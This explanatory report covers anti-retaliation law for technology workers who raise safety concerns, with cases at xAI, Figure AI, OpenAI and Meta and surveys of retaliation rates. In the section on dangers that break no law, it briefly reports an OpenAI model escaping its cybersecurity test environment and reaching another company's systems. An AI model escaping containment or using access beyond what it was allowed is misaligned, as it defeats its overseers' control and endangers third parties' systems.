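# Anti-Retaliation Safeguards for Technology Workers Who Report Safety Concerns to Regulators or the Press

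## Who reports, to whom, and what counts as retaliation

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an employer to someone able to act on it. The US Labor Department's *Whistleblower protections* defines the term more briefly for workers, as someone who reports conditions they believe to be "unsafe or illegal". Retaliation is any harm the employer does to the worker because of the report. Anti-retaliation safeguards are the laws, contract terms and company policies meant to prevent that harm or compensate for it.

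A worker with a safety concern can take it to the employer, a regulator or the press. The employer (a manager, a compliance office or the board) can usually fix the problem fastest, but is also the one that can punish the worker for raising it. A regulator can investigate and impose penalties if any agency has authority over the product. A journalist has no such powers but can inform the public and the regulator. Lawyers call a report to the press or the public a public disclosure, and many laws that protect reports to employers and regulators do not clearly protect public disclosures.

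Outsiders depend on these reports because companies keep much of the important information about a product's safety internal. The recitals of the European Union's whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), describe reports as one source of the information authorities use to find, investigate and prosecute breaches, and add that fear of retaliation often discourages people from reporting. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), a group of thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made the same point about their own industry. They wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their protective measures work, and that the companies then had only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil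 society. The signatories had an interest in making this argument because they were seeking protection for themselves, but their factual claim is hard to dispute. If a company never ran a safety test, for example, there would be no results for an outsider to find.

In an invented case, an engineer at a private AI company in the United States learns that the company skipped a required safety test before it released a model. Her manager tells her to drop the matter. She considers telling a regulator or a reporter. Part of her pay is in shares that she will earn only if she stays, and her H-1B visa, a temporary visa for skilled workers, depends on her job.

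### Employment at will

Unless a particular law forbids it, a company may dismiss a worker who reports a safety concern. Every state except Montana presumes that employment is at will, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). In *The employment-at-will doctrine*, Muhl (2001) dates the rule to the second half of the nineteenth century and gives its classic form: the employer may dismiss for good cause, bad cause or no cause. Montana has required good cause since 1987, once a probationary period has passed. The at-will rule also lets an employer cut pay or benefits without notice. Contracts can override it, but US companies typically negotiate individual contracts only with senior people, and the collective agreements that require cause for dismissal cover unionised workers.

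The traditional justification for at-will employment was that employers should be free to dismiss workers at any moment because workers are free to quit at any moment. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1981 in *Palmateer v. International Harvester*, in which a man said that his employer had fired him for giving police information about a coworker's possible crimes. According to Muhl, the court reasoned that large companies and their workers' skills had become more specialised, which made the workers less marketable, so the two sides no longer bargained as equals. This fairly describes someone who specialises in testing very large AI models, since few companies build them.

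Under the default rule, an employer can lawfully fire a worker for any reason, including reporting a danger. Protection therefore has to come from an exception that prohibits firing for that reason.

Some exceptions to at-will employment come from statutes and others from judges. Muhl sorts the judge-made exceptions by their legal basis. The most widespread, which 43 states recognised in October 2000, forbids dismissals that violate a state's public policy. It began in California in 1959 with Peter Petermann, whose employer, a union, told him to lie to a legislative committee and fired him the day after he told the truth. Another exception, then recognised in 38 states, treats an employer's assurances as an implied contract, such as a handbook's promise to dismiss workers only for just cause. Employers can defeat it by printing a clear disclaimer in the handbook, so a company's written promise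 not to retaliate may offer less legal protection than it appears to. Eleven states read a duty of good faith into employment. These counts are old, and rulings differ considerably between states. New York's highest court refused to create a public-policy exception because it thought legislators were better placed to design one.

An older count by the National Conference of State Legislatures found about seventeen states with general whistleblower statutes for private-sector workers. In the other states, a worker has to search narrower laws, such as those on workplace safety, pollution or accounting fraud, for one that happens to apply.

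### The forms of retaliation

Dismissal is the plainest form of retaliation. An employer can also force a worker out by making working conditions so intolerable that the worker quits, which lawyers call constructive discharge. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that receives retaliation complaints under many federal laws, lists both in its guidance *Retaliation*.

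Short of dismissing a worker, the employer can demote her, move her to a worse post, keep her out of meetings and training, or give her bad reviews. OSHA also counts isolating, ostracising or mocking a worker, and falsely accusing her of poor performance, as retaliation. Each of these acts is easy to deny on its own. A bad review also gives the employer a documented reason for a later dismissal.

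Equity matters more in technology than in most industries. Companies often pay partly in shares or options that vest, or become the worker's property, in instalments over several years. A worker who leaves or is dismissed usually forfeits whatever has not vested, so dismissal can cost her far more than her salary. Firing her a week before a vesting date would resemble the textbook cases of bad-faith dismissal that NCSL describes, such as firing a salesman just before a large commission falls due. But few states recognise the good-faith duty, and NCSL notes that courts have seldom held employers liable under it. Vested equity can be at risk too. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million of it in 2024 by refusing to sign a non-disparagement clause,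 a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

A company can also sue, or threaten to sue, an engineer who may have broken a confidentiality agreement by describing an unreleased system to a reporter or taking documents home to prove her point. The threat alone can have much of the effect of a lawsuit, because she has to pay a lawyer to find out how serious it is.

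Retaliation can continue after a worker leaves a company. OSHA counts blacklisting as retaliation and defines it as intentionally interfering with someone's ability to get future employment. In a field with a handful of large employers, a worker whose name has been in the newspapers may have trouble getting hired even if her former manager does little to interfere. OSHA also counts failure to hire as retaliation, so a company that turns her away because of her report has still retaliated under OSHA's definition.

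The engineer on an H-1B visa may lose her right to stay in the country if she loses her job. Under the current rule, she and her family may remain for up to 60 days after the job ends, or until her authorised stay expires if that comes sooner. Shen's *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, points out that this grace period gives no right to work and that officials may shorten it. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *DHS Strikes Again* (2026) reports that they rarely have. On 11 September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security proposed to abolish the grace period. El Cronista's *Foreign workers who lose their jobs in the U.S* explains that a worker would then fall out of status the day after the job ended. Public comment closed on 10 November, and the article still described the change as a proposal.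 OSHA treats reporting a worker to the immigration authorities as retaliation, but the engineer's employer need not contact anyone, because the loss of status follows from the dismissal. If she has already had to leave the country, winning a legal case much later is of limited use to her.

Article 19 of the EU directive lists fifteen forms of retaliation, including several that a list built around American employees would miss, such as failure to renew a temporary contract, early cancellation of a contract for goods or services (which matters to outside testers and consultants), cancellation of a licence or permit, damage to a person's reputation on social media, and psychiatric or medical referrals. It does not name lawsuits, equity or immigration status. However, the fifteen items are examples under a ban on "any form of retaliation", and one of them, financial loss, would presumably cover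 forfeited shares. It less obviously covers a lawsuit or a lost visa.

### What a claim must show

If the company fires the engineer after she reports, she generally has to show four things to win a retaliation claim: she made a protected disclosure, the employer knew or suspected that she had, the employer harmed her, and it did so because of the disclosure. OSHA sets out these elements for the more than 20 federal laws it enforces.

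A protected disclosure is a report for which a given law shields the worker from retaliation. Whether a report qualifies depends on what she reported, whom she told and what she believed, and the details vary by law. OSHA's general description covers reports to the employer, regulators and law enforcement, but does not mention the press. Most of these laws require only a reasonable belief, so a worker can be wrong and still be protected. For example, if she reported that a safety test had been skipped when another team had run it under a different name, her report would still generally count, provided that someone with her knowledge could reasonably have believed it was skipped.

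A worker who claims retaliation must show that her employer knew, or at least suspected, that she made the report. This creates an awkward choice, because reporting anonymously is the best defence against reprisal but makes the employer's knowledge harder to prove. If the company works out who she is and fires her, her own efforts to stay hidden may have left her with little evidence that it knew.

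Retaliation requires fairly little harm. OSHA calls an action adverse if it would dissuade a reasonable employee from raising a concern, and gives a refused shift swap as an example. A woman told her employer that she had called the agency about a fire hazard. A few days later the employer refused to let her swap a shift, while her colleagues could still swap theirs.

The same example shows how workers prove the causal link, which is where employers have the most room to argue. Nobody admits a motive, so the evidence is the timing and the difference in treatment. A software company can usually offer another explanation, such as a reorganisation or a poor review, and the result may then depend on how strong a link the law requires. Some federal laws use a contributing-factor test, which requires the worker to show only that her report played some part in the decision.

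### Dangerous but not illegal

The first of those four elements is particularly hard for safety reports to meet, because many laws protect reports of violations, and a product can be dangerous without breaking any law.

George Geary sold tubular steel products to oil and gas companies for United States Steel. According to Quimbee's case brief, *Geary v. United States Steel Corp*, he came to believe that a new product was dangerous and inadequately tested, and he told his supervisors. He was not a safety expert, and his job did not involve judging safety. The company dismissed him, and he sued. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ruled against him in *Geary v. United States Steel Corp* (1974), holding that the employer had a plausible and legitimate reason to end an at-will job and that the dismissal violated no clear mandate of public policy.

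Richard Green, who inspected aircraft parts in California, said that his employer had fired him for complaining to supervisors that it was shipping defective parts. Like Geary, he had complained internally about a dangerous product before being dismissed, but Green could point to regulations that the shipments violated. Although his expertise may have made him a more sympathetic plaintiff, his claim depended on those regulations. FindLaw's *Employment Law Group Update* reports that the California Supreme Court reinstated the claim in 1998 by five votes to two, holding that administrative regulations can supply the public policy that limits dismissal.

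Advocate Magazine's *Wrongful termination in violation of public policy* lists the conditions of California's test: the policy must still appear in a constitution, statute or regulation, and it must benefit the public, be substantial and fundamental, and have been well established when the dismissal took place. The last condition is hard to meet for workers who report concerns about new technology, because the relevant rules are often written only after an accident.

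One argument for the restriction is that, without a written rule, a court has to decide for itself which products are too dangerous, and any engineer who loses a dispute about testing could sue. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took roughly this view in *Brockmeyer v. Dun & Bradstreet* (1983), ruling that "praiseworthy" conduct, or conduct of some benefit to the public, was not enough to protect a worker. The judges wanted employers to keep some freedom over staffing.

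Protecting only reports of illegal activity offers less to workers in industries that legislators have not yet regulated. Hilton and colleagues objected that ordinary whistleblower protections have this focus, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Sayidali and colleagues, who are campaigning for a federal AI bill, cite a recent case in which an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They argue that if an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, it is unclear whether any law would have protected that employee. They would prefer to protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger whether or not anyone has broken a law, a standard that already applies to federal government employees. This does not fully answer the Wisconsin judges, since somebody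 still has to decide what counts as substantial, but the word "specific" at least excludes general unease about a technology.

The invented engineer's legal position therefore depends heavily on what required the test. If a regulation did, her position is close to Green's. If only the company's own safety policy did, it is much closer to Geary's, although she understands the product far better than he did. A statute requiring the company to follow its own published policy would change her position, because skipping the test would then be a violation.

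### What "effective" could mean

A safeguard might be effective because fewer workers suffer reprisals for reporting, because those who do suffer them get better compensation, because more workers report, or because fewer accidents happen. It can achieve one of these without the others. Generous compensation helps a worker after a reprisal but may do little to deter a company that can easily afford it. More reports will include more mistaken ones, which take up a regulator's time.

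A law can make reporting safer and still lead to more cases of retaliation, because more workers report. Suppose that before a new law, 100 workers report dangers and 30 of them suffer retaliation, and that afterwards 200 report and 40 suffer it. The risk to each reporter has fallen from 30% to 20%, and the number of reports has doubled. But anyone who counted only cases of retaliation would see a rise of a third and might conclude that the law had failed.

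The public presumably wants fewer accidents, which is the hardest of the four to measure. Serious accidents are rare and have many causes, and those prevented by a warning can't be counted.

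## Cases of technology workers who raised safety concerns

Much of what the public knows about retaliation in technology companies comes from individual disputes. The record of each dispute is lopsided because a worker who sues sets out her version of events at length in a complaint, while the employer typically answers reporters in a sentence or two. Four prominent disputes have arisen since 2025, at xAI, Figure AI, OpenAI and Meta. As far as public reports show, no court had decided by December 2026 whether retaliation took place in any of them, so the workers' claims about their employers' motives remain allegations.

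### Devin Kim and xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2024 and came to lead its research tooling for post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a trained model's behavior. He alleges that he repeatedly warned executives that Grok, the company's chatbot, lacked adequate safeguards. The warnings he describes were all internal. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), his lawyers wrote that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, from promoting discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction.

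In 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised, blaming outdated code and manipulation by users. Kim says he then re-examined Grok's political bias and pushed for stricter guardrails, despite resistance from his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba. In *Is Grok unsafe?*, Financial Express reports a more serious allegation, that Ba misrepresented metrics for a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid an audit that European Union rules required. Kim also alleges that Ba said he would rather release an unsafe model than a poorly performing one, and that Musk had to step in.

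Kim had scheduled a presentation of his safety findings for mid-September 2025. He alleges that Ba called him into his office just before the presentation and told him they should go their separate ways. On 9 June 2026, Kim sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court for retaliation and wrongful discharge. He wants compensatory and punitive damages and a declaration that the companies broke California's whistleblower law. Neither company had commented when the lawsuit was first reported, and no ruling or settlement appears to have become public by December 2026.

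Kim's lawyers portray him as carrying out Musk's instructions on safety testing while Ba ignored them. That may help Kim, because it makes his warnings look like part of his job. But xAI could use the same account to argue that two managers fell out and the senior one won. Ba, who best knows why Kim lost his job, left xAI for the University of Toronto in February 2026.

### Robert Gruendel and Figure AI

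Figure AI makes humanoid robots and hopes to have more than 200,000 of them in factories and homes by 2029. Robert Gruendel, its head of product safety, alleges that he told the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He says one had already cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, reports that Gruendel had prepared a safety plan for two prospective investors and warned executives not to weaken it. According to Gruendel, the company "gutted" the plan the same month it closed a large investment round. He believes this could have misled the investors.

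Figure AI dismissed Gruendel in September 2025. He says the company gave him a vague explanation about a change in business direction. The company now says he performed poorly and that his allegations are false. He sued in federal court in California that November, asking for damages and a jury trial. No ruling on his claims appears to have become public by December 2026.

If Gruendel is right about what the company first told him, its change of explanation matters because American courts often let juries treat shifting reasons as a sign that the employer is hiding the real one. But managers give departing workers softer reasons than they would give a judge, and a company can have more than one reason for a dismissal. The refrigerator door would support his warning about the robots, but even a correct warning does not show why the company fired him.

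### The OpenAI safety executive

Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to the launch of an "adult mode" and raising concerns about child safety. They describe her objections as internal. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She denies the discrimination allegation. No lawsuit over the dismissal appears to be public.

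Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost no one can prove that the executive's dismissal was retaliation, and that this alone discourages her former coworkers from speaking up. They are right that retaliation is hard to prove, but the same facts make it just as hard for OpenAI to clear itself. Outsiders find an allegation of misconduct harder to assess than one of poor work, because the evidence is usually part of a confidential personnel investigation and involves a colleague who also has a claim to privacy. OpenAI would also have had to act on a well-founded discrimination complaint regardless of what the executive had said about the product. A safeguard that barred companies from dismissing anyone who had raised a concern would protect some people who had mistreated their colleagues.

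### Attaullah Baig and Meta

Attaullah Baig worked on security at WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, from 2021 to 2025. He alleges that soon after he joined, a red-team exercise (a test in which staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses) showed that about 1,500 engineers could copy or steal user data without leaving a trace. *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit* (Hendrix, 2025) lists six failures that Baig says he presented to WhatsApp's leaders in October 2022. For example, he said that the company had no complete inventory of the data it collected and no round-the-clock team watching for breaches, and that attackers were taking over about 100,000 accounts a day. He believed these failures violated a 2020 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The order had also imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook.

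In January 2024, Baig wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, alleging that the company's central security team had falsified reports. That November he filed a report with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in December he wrote to Zuckerberg again to tell him about it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025), Meta fired him in February 2025, less than two months after the second letter and a month after he told the company about a retaliation complaint to OSHA. He alleges that the retaliation began years earlier, with worse performance reviews, verbal warnings, micromanagement and the sabotage of his projects.

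Meta says it dismissed Baig for poor performance and that several senior engineers had independently judged his work below expectations. It also disputes his claim to have been WhatsApp's head of security, describing him as a low-level engineering manager with several directors above him. His lawyer responded by sending reporters emails in which Meta employees had used that title. The dispute affects how credible Baig seems, but a junior manager's report can also be protected.

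OSHA may have made the only official finding about retaliation in the four recent disputes, and it went against the worker. NDTV's *Ex-WhatsApp Executive Sues Meta Over Alleged Security Failures* (2025) reports Meta's statement that the agency dismissed Baig's initial complaint after finding no retaliation. Baig told the court that more than 180 days had passed without a final decision, which allowed him to take the claim to federal court. Both statements could be true, because a worker can ask a Labor Department judge to review an OSHA dismissal, so the dismissal is not necessarily the department's final decision.

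Baig sued Meta and five executives in September 2025 under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the suit on 23 March 2026 but left him free to try again. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) reports her finding that he had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of SEC rules on cybersecurity disclosures, or set out the elements of securities or wire fraud. Gina Kim's *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now* (2026) adds that his cybersecurity reports did not concern internal accounting controls. Baig's original concern was that engineers and attackers could access people's private data, but to win protection under this law he had to show that he had reported something closer to deceiving shareholders.

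*Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit* (Berg, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the court had let part of the case continue because Baig's redrafted complaint now plausibly alleged that he had reported violations of SEC rules. In October, Meta asked the court to dismiss the fourth version permanently, arguing that Baig still had not shown that the managers responsible knew of his protected reports, according to *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* (Eslinger, 2026). *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 27 November the court ruled that Meta and three executives must face the claim, because Baig had plausibly alleged that they knew about or suspected those reports.

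The November ruling allows Baig to try to prove his allegations, but it does not find that retaliation occurred. At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. Baig needed four versions of his complaint to get this ruling, which came 21 months after his dismissal.

### Theranos, Google and Facebook

Tyler Shultz worked at Theranos, a company that claimed to run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. In 2014 he told its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, that its quality checks were unreliable, and he wrote to New York State's health department under a false name. He resigned after a senior executive dismissed his concerns, and later became a source for John Carreyrou, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*. Theranos suspected him, and its lawyers confronted him at the home of his grandfather, who sat on the company's board.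 They accused him of leaking trade secrets and pressed him to sign a statement, but he refused. Private investigators followed him, and his family ran up large legal bills, although Theranos never sued him. The company publicly denied the newspaper's account of its technology, but in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors. The verdict supported Shultz's concerns, although the jury did not have to decide whether Theranos had retaliated against him.

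Timnit Gebru co-led a team on the ethics of AI at Google until December 2020. She had written a paper with colleagues about the risks of large language models, and Google told her to withdraw it or remove its employees' names. She objected and set conditions for staying, offering to agree on a leaving date if Google did not meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. She says that the company fired her, while Google's head of AI said that she had resigned and that the paper had ignored relevant research. She does not appear to have sued. The distinction matters legally because a worker who resigned has no dismissal to challenge unless she can show constructive discharge.

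Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied internal research on matters such as Instagram's effects on teenagers before she left the company in 2021. She gave documents to the SEC and the *Wall Street Journal*, then identified herself on television and testified to the Senate. Facebook said that she had misrepresented its work, but it does not appear to have sued her. Publicity may have protected her, because suing a witness who had just testified to Congress would have looked like retaliation.

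Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, also resigned before speaking out. He left in September 2026, reportedly giving up unvested equity, and warned publicly that AI could kill all humans. A worker who resigns first no longer has to fear dismissal but loses some of what a dismissed worker would lose, and the former employer can still sue or blacklist them.

### Inside first, outside later

By their own accounts, Kim, Gruendel, Baig, Gebru and the OpenAI executive lost their jobs against their will. As far as public accounts show, only Baig had gone to a regulator before that happened, and he says the retaliation began while his reports were still internal. Theranos threatened Shultz after he had reported outside the company and resigned. Haugen and Coxon left voluntarily. A law that protected only reports to regulators and the press would therefore have been of little use to four of the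 five who say they lost their jobs against their will, because they had not yet made such a report.

This order of events is unsurprising, because workers usually tell a manager first, and the manager then knows whom to blame. A company that wants to prevent a report to a regulator also has the most to gain by acting early, although these cases do not prove that any of the employers had that aim.

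Current employees mostly allege that they were dismissed, and only Baig describes a long series of smaller harms beforehand. Former employees are more likely to face legal pressure. Law360's *Facebook's Ex-Policy Director Sues Meta Over Gag Order* reports that Sarah Wynn-Williams, once a policy director at Facebook, sued Meta in June 2026. She alleges that the company violated her right to free speech by going to an arbitrator to stop her from disclosing misconduct. Daniel Kokotajlo's dispute with OpenAI put his vested equity at risk after he had left, and the submersible company OceanGate sued its former employee David Lochridge, who had warned about the safety of its vessel.

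The three recent lawsuits also share a legal strategy. Kim, Gruendel and Baig each describe a danger and then connect it to a possible violation of law: unlawful discrimination at xAI, misled investors at Figure AI, and misleading statements to shareholders at Meta. Their lawyers had good reason to do this, because many laws protect only reports of violations. But the complaints may therefore give a distorted picture of what worried the workers at the time. Gruendel, for example, was presumably more worried that a robot would break someone's skull than that investors had been misled.

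### How a rival explanation blocks proof

Employers responded to most of these allegations by giving another reason for the departure. Meta and Figure AI cite poor performance, OpenAI cites misconduct, and Google says the worker resigned. Any of these explanations could be true even if the worker was right about the danger, and an employer with a legitimate reason to dismiss a worker may also welcome her departure.

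The employer holds most of the evidence that could settle the question, including reviews, messages between managers and records of how it treated similar workers. The worker usually loses access to the company's systems on the day she loses her job. She can demand documents once her lawsuit reaches discovery, but a judge may dismiss it before then. Meta argued in its October motion, for example, that Baig had not shown what particular managers knew, which is difficult for a former employee to show without their messages.

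Bad performance reviews written after a worker complains are especially ambiguous, because they may record a real decline or be part of the retaliation. Comparing them with reviews from before the complaint can help distinguish the two, but Baig says he found the problems shortly after he joined, so there may be very little earlier record to compare. Kim is better placed, since he says xAI promoted him to a leadership role within months of hiring him, and xAI has not publicly criticised his work.

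Employers can fault safety staff for the same behaviour that constitutes reporting a concern. A head of product safety who keeps objecting to a launch is doing the job he was hired to do, but a colleague under pressure to ship may see him as obstructive. Gruendel alleges that executives treated his warnings as obstacles. If a performance review describes someone as "difficult to work with", the phrase might refer to his manners or to the content of his warnings, and a court cannot easily tell which.

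Employers may reasonably suspect that a worker who expects to be dismissed will file a report first to make the dismissal look like retaliation. Carl Woog, a WhatsApp vice president, suggested something similar about Baig when he described a "familiar playbook" in which employees dismissed for poor performance make distorted claims afterwards. Baig's chronology weakens that suggestion, since he says he raised the problems from 2021 onwards. However, he went to the SEC only in November 2024, when by his own account his relations with his managers were already bad. That timing helps him prove a link between the SEC report and his dismissal, but it is also consistent with his having expected the dismissal when he reported.

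Laws that use a contributing-factor test make retaliation easier to prove, because the worker does not have to show that the employer's explanation is false. She still needs evidence that her report contributed to the employer's decision, and suspicious timing may be the only evidence she has.

### The cases nobody hears about

Even if every allegation in these disputes were true, they would not show how often technology companies punish people who raise concerns, because public cases are a biased sample. A dispute becomes public when a worker sues, talks to a reporter or is prominent enough for a reporter to notice, and these workers differ from those whose disputes stay private.

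Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 technology workers raise safety concerns in a year, that their employers fire 50 of them, and that ten of the 50 sue. Newspaper readers who learned only of those ten might conclude that dismissal is almost certain, when the true rate would be 5%. Suppose also that the same companies fire 5% of comparable workers who raise no concerns. Then raising concerns would not have changed the average risk of dismissal, although some of the 50 might still have suffered retaliation. Readers would see the same ten cases whatever the dismissal rate among workers who raised no concerns.

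The 950 workers who kept their jobs are missing partly because successful reports attract little attention. If an engineer tells her manager that a safety test on a model was skipped, and the manager runs the test, there is no lawsuit and usually no news story. The companies with the best internal reporting may therefore leave the least public evidence of it.

The sample also leaves out many workers who suffered retaliation. Some cannot afford a lawyer, and others would rather find a new job than become known for suing the last one. An engineer whose visa depends on her employment may have to leave the country before she can do either. Employers often settle strong claims before trial and ask for confidentiality in return, so the cases that stay public longest are those that neither side would settle. A list of public rulings is therefore probably a poor guide to how often workers get compensation,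 because it omits those who received money in exchange for silence.

The record includes few workers without a public profile. The people in the four recent disputes were a senior executive, a head of product safety, an early employee with a leadership role, and a security manager who wrote directly to Zuckerberg. Shultz was junior, but he had a family that could pay his lawyers. Contractors and junior testers also see dangerous products, and they may well fare worse when they report them.

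Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Jennifer Gibson, a lawyer for Baig, told Bloomberg Government that she could not think of another company with as many whistleblowers as Meta. Meta might treat its critics unusually badly or have more to hide. It also employs many people and attracts many reporters, and its workers may be more willing to speak up because they have seen colleagues do it. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without knowing how many Meta employees raised concerns and what happened to each.

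Cases can also go unnoticed when workers sue months after leaving. On 3 October 2025, Kim announced on X that September had been his last month at xAI. The opening of the post, which LatestLY reproduces in *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims*, reads like an ordinary farewell in which he recalled joining the team early and praised the systems it had built. He sued eight months later, but anyone counting whistleblowers in autumn 2025 would have had little reason to include him.

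## Surveys of how often reporters are punished

A survey of a whole workforce can include people who never appear in newspapers or court records, such as workers who reported a danger and kept their jobs. Estimates of how many workers suffer retaliation after reporting still range from about a third to more than 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in whom researchers surveyed and what they asked.

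### Retaliation and the fear of it

The share of reporters who suffer retaliation is different from the share of witnesses who stay silent because they fear it, though people often confuse the two. For example, 200 workers at a hypothetical company see wrongdoing and 120 of them report it. The company retaliates against 30 of those who report. The other 80 witnesses stay silent, 48 of them out of fear. The retaliation rate is 30 out of 120, or 25%. The share of witnesses silenced by fear is 48 out of 200, or 24%. Someone writing a press release could also accurately say that 60% of silent witnesses kept quiet out of fear, because 48 is 60% of 80.

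The two rates can move in opposite directions. If the company became known for firing people who complain, perhaps only workers with a powerful ally in management would still report. The retaliation rate might then fall because many others were too afraid to report. A low retaliation rate is therefore weak evidence that reporting is safe, unless most witnesses also report.

Some surveys measure fear of reporting rather than either rate. Outten & Golden's *Trust @Work* (2026) describes a November 2025 poll of 1,051 employed American adults, weighted to match the workforce by age, sex, region, race and education. In the poll, 33% said that fear of negative consequences would prevent them from reporting issues at work. But only 22% had witnessed or learned of illegal or unethical conduct, so most of the answers were predictions about a situation the respondent had not faced. The answers also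 depended on the wording. In the same poll, 73% said they would feel comfortable reporting such conduct to management. The two figures add up to 106%, so at least 6% of respondents must have given both answers. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, drew attention to the 33%.

### Why samples of known whistleblowers run high

Studies that start from known whistleblowers share the bias of public cases, and a calculation shows how much this can raise the measured rate of retaliation. The first *Whistling While They Work* study, an Australian survey summarised by the Crime and Corruption Commission (2007), found that 28% of 7,663 respondents had formally reported the most serious wrongdoing they had observed. At that rate, 10,000 employees would include 2,800 reporters.

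The remaining numbers are invented. Suppose employers retaliate against 700 of the 2,800, or 25%. Suppose also that 10% of those 700 become publicly known, through a lawsuit, a newspaper or a campaign group, but only 1% of the other 2,100 do. A researcher who tracked down every publicly known whistleblower would find 70 who had suffered retaliation and 21 who had not, and would report a retaliation rate of 77%.

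Of all reporters, 25% suffered retaliation. Because they were ten times as likely to become known as those who did not, about 77% of known whistleblowers had suffered it. A larger sample of known whistleblowers would not correct this bias.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. They found retaliation in 57–67% of the cases, a range that reflects unclear records in some of them. They acknowledge that their sample favours famous cases and includes only people whose reports succeeded. They defend it by noting that some of its patterns match broader research, such as the tendency of whistleblowers to turn to outsiders over time. This supports those patterns but does not show that the retaliation rate is representative.

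Only four of the 30 had sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to how they chose the cases. Anonymous whistleblowers are harder to punish, so a sample that leaves them out will tend to show more retaliation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, compared six named whistleblowers with 16 cases in which insiders had raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists within about a year. A study confined to named people would have missed all 16. Even all 22 cases together cannot show how often whistleblowers are punished, because nobody knows how many AI workers raised concerns without reaching a journalist.

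### Surveys of whole workforces

The largest survey of employees in general is the Global Business Ethics Survey. For the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023), the polling company Ipsos questioned 75,495 employees in 42 countries, including 4,938 in the United States, between August 2022 and January 2023. Respondents came from an online panel and worked at least 20 hours a week for a single employer. The survey covered 26 types of misconduct. In the median country, 65% of employees had observed at least one type in the past 12 months, 72% of those had reported it, and 46% of those who reported it said they had experienced retaliation.

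Multiplying the three figures suggests that about 22% of all employees perceive retaliation for reporting in a single year, although medians from different countries do not multiply exactly. That share seems implausibly high for serious reprisals worldwide, so the 46% probably includes many minor reprisals for reporting minor misconduct. It also counts people who perceived retaliation after only some of their reports, and it depends on reporters' own views of why a manager acted badly.

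A list of 26 items probably reminds people of incidents that a single general question would not. That would help explain why 65% of employees in this survey had seen misconduct, compared with 22% in Outten & Golden's. Witnesses who needed the reminder probably saw something less serious than a product that could kill people. The two surveys' retaliation rates are not directly comparable because they come from different groups of witnesses.

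*Whistling While They Work 2*, the successor to the Australian study, shows how much the definition of harm matters. *Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019) describes its questionnaires, which 17,778 people from 36 public bodies and ten businesses or non-profit organisations in Australia and New Zealand completed in 2017 and 2018. Of these, 7,326 had observed wrongdoing in their current or a previous organisation, and 5,055 had raised concerns about the most serious case. The researchers also asked 3,604 managers and governance professionals, such as auditors and compliance staff, about the most serious case they knew of that someone else had reported.

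Griffith University, which led the project, announced that 81.6% of reporters had faced repercussions. It also said that 42% felt mistreated "before their complaint", which looks like a wording error. Third Sector's *An overwhelming 81 per cent of whistleblowers face negative repercussions* gives the more natural reading, that 42% said they were treated unfairly for speaking out. The managers and governance professionals reported harassment or direct harm to the whistleblower's employment in at least 34% of their cases.

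One study can therefore support a headline figure of 82%, 42% or 34%. The highest figure probably includes harm that no employer intended, since waiting for an investigation to finish can be stressful even when everyone behaves well. The two lower figures are probably closer to the rate of retaliation. The 34% comes from managers, who had little reason to exaggerate how badly their own organisations behaved, so it is harder to dismiss as a complaint from disgruntled staff. But the managers chose which cases to describe, so their answers do not show that the reporters were wrong about the rest.

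Brown acknowledges that the sample was probably not representative, because most of the organisations already had a strong interest in handling whistleblowing well. Around 70% of witnesses in the study reported what they saw, whereas most research suggests about half do. Less committed employers might treat reporters worse, in which case the study's rates of mistreatment would be too low for the average workplace.

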